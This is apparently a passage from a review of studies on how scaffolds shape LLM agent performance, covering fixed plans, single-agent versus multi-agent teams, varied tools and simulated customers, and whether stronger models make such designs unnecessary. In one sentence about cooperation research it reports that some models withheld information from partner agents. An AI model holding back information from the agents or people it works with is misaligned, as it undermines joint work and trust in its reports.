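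A written plan is a looser kind of guidance, since the model can depart from it. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, a fixed plan raised success by 7.2 percentage points over a sham plan, across four models and 23 retail tasks. The 90% interval ran from 1.2 to 13.4 points, so the benefit is probably real but could be very small. Two of the models, Qwen and Kimi, started with similar success rates but responded differently to the plan. Qwen gained 17.0 points over the sham when it wrote its own plan, but it is unclear from the data whether its own plans were better or worse than the fixed ones. The experiment included only retail tasks, so it didn't measure how much of the gain would remain in another service.

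Other kinds of work give mixed results. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Agentless, a software-repair program that follows a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing a repair and checking it. Agentless did better than agents that planned their own steps. *FDABench* (2025) tested 12 models on data-analysis questions with four kinds of workflow. The planning workflow was cost-efficient but did much worse on hard questions, while the workflow with several agents working together held up better.

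These studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their gains can't be compared directly. Their results are consistent with the idea that a fixed order of steps helps most when the steps are the same every time. Testing this would require running one model with both scaffolds on routine requests and on requests the workflow's designer had never seen.

### One agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better controlled comparison. The study tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, with the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents discussing the task as equals, agents with a coordinator that divides the work and checks the results, and agents with both discussion and a coordinator.

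The table compares a single agent with a coordinated team, averaged over the models:

| Kind of task | One agent | Coordinated team | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.1 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −0.8 |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | −1.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −6.6 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −28.6 |

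A company that adopted the coordinated team because of the financial result would have gained 28.2 points on financial tasks and lost an average of 7.5 points on the other five kinds of task, a retained gain of −0.27 (−7.5 ÷ 28.2).

The records of individual runs suggest why teams of agents suit financial analysis better than crafting in Minecraft. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which everyone could already see, and used much of its budget on messages. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance.

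Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule to predict when a team would help, and found that extra agents seldom improved results once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. In the published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), this threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of configurations on the software and command-line tasks. Neither kind of task was in an earlier version of the study, so this is a reasonable test on unfamiliar work, although each configuration had only 20 tasks. The threshold is less useful for weaker agents. Single agents scored below it on the command-line tasks, but the coordinated team still performed worse than they did.

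Their more detailed formula has weaker support outside the tasks used to build it. Kim and Liu (2026) wrote in a Google blog post about the study that the formula picks the best design for 87% of "unseen tasks". The paper describes these as held-out combinations of model, design and benchmark. Other combinations from the same benchmarks were used to fit the formula. The share of variation the formula explained (cross-validated $R^2$) also fell from 0.51 to 0.37 after the study grew from four benchmarks to six. The published version presents the formula as a way to choose designs within a domain.

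Customer-service agents that already complete about 85% of τ-bench's tasks are far above the 45% threshold, which suggests that adding more agents would help them little. This is an extrapolation, because none of the six benchmarks includes a customer. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also gives little reason to expect teams to help automatically, since it reports that two coding models did worse together than one did alone.

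A design change that improves cooperation may help only some models. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible joint result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Explicit rules for cooperating roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the necessary skill. Models that withheld information from their partners benefited more from a small reward for sharing it.

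### Varied tools and customers

Training on a wider range of conditions should stop a model from relying on details that happen to stay the same in a narrower training set. If a tool's name changes between training examples while its description stays accurate, the model does better by using the description. Training this way would address the failures of agents trained on fixed action names. Ishmam and Marino's web agents offer only partial support, because the model trained on several website designs was also trained on more recordings.

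The evidence on varying the simulated customers is weaker. Zhao and colleagues trained their service agents with only GPT-4o playing the customer, so their results can't show whether a wider range of simulated customers would have helped. A better experiment would train one copy of a model on 2,000 conversations with one simulator and another copy on 400 conversations with each of five, then test both copies on a sixth simulator and a group of real people.

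The people are necessary because simulators share habits such as politeness, so a good result with the sixth would say little about blunter customers.

Liu, Chen, Setti, Singh and their colleagues all relied on the split instructions that Laban and colleagues created, so their successes are not independent evidence that their remedies for requests spread over several messages would work elsewhere. In the usual simulation, the user supplies every piece of the request and never leaves, so an agent is not penalized for repeatedly asking for more information. A real customer who thinks the request is already complete may give up if the agent keeps asking.

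SymptomAI is a partial exception because it found that chatbots told to lead the interview were more accurate with people describing their own symptoms, but it tested only one model, and only in health. *Beyond IVR* reports that agents with its kind of workflow handle more than 6,000 customer interactions a day. That shows the design is practical, but not how the same model would have done without the workflow.

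### Whether stronger models make these designs unnecessary

A developer might reasonably skip these design changes and wait for a better model. In the results on teams, extra agents helped less as single agents improved, which supports waiting. Similarly, a workflow that compensates for a model's poor planning could become a burden once the model plans well.

However, some design changes still help stronger models. Rewriting scattered requests raised GPT-5.2's score by slightly more than it raised the much weaker GPT-4o-mini's. It also raised GPT-5.2's consistency from 46.8 to 63.5. Liu and colleagues measured consistency as 100 minus the average gap between a model's best and worst scores in five runs. Li and colleagues also found that newer models still performed worse on split instructions.

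Scaffolds for customer service also remain hard to build. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a company's records, a client to question and a limited budget, and asked them to build a complete service agent. The best model, Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9% of tests with new simulated users, while a reference agent built by experts passed 82.2%. This gap suggests that the design around a model still matters even when the model is capable. However, the agents may not all have run on the same model, so design may not explain the whole difference.

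Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy over two years of model releases. This weakens the case for waiting for better models, but it doesn't show that any particular design change improves reliability. The evidence suggests that extra agents are the easiest of these designs to do without as models improve, while help with scattered requests was still worth having in early 2026. A company can check this for its own agent by testing it with and without each change whenever it adopts a new model.
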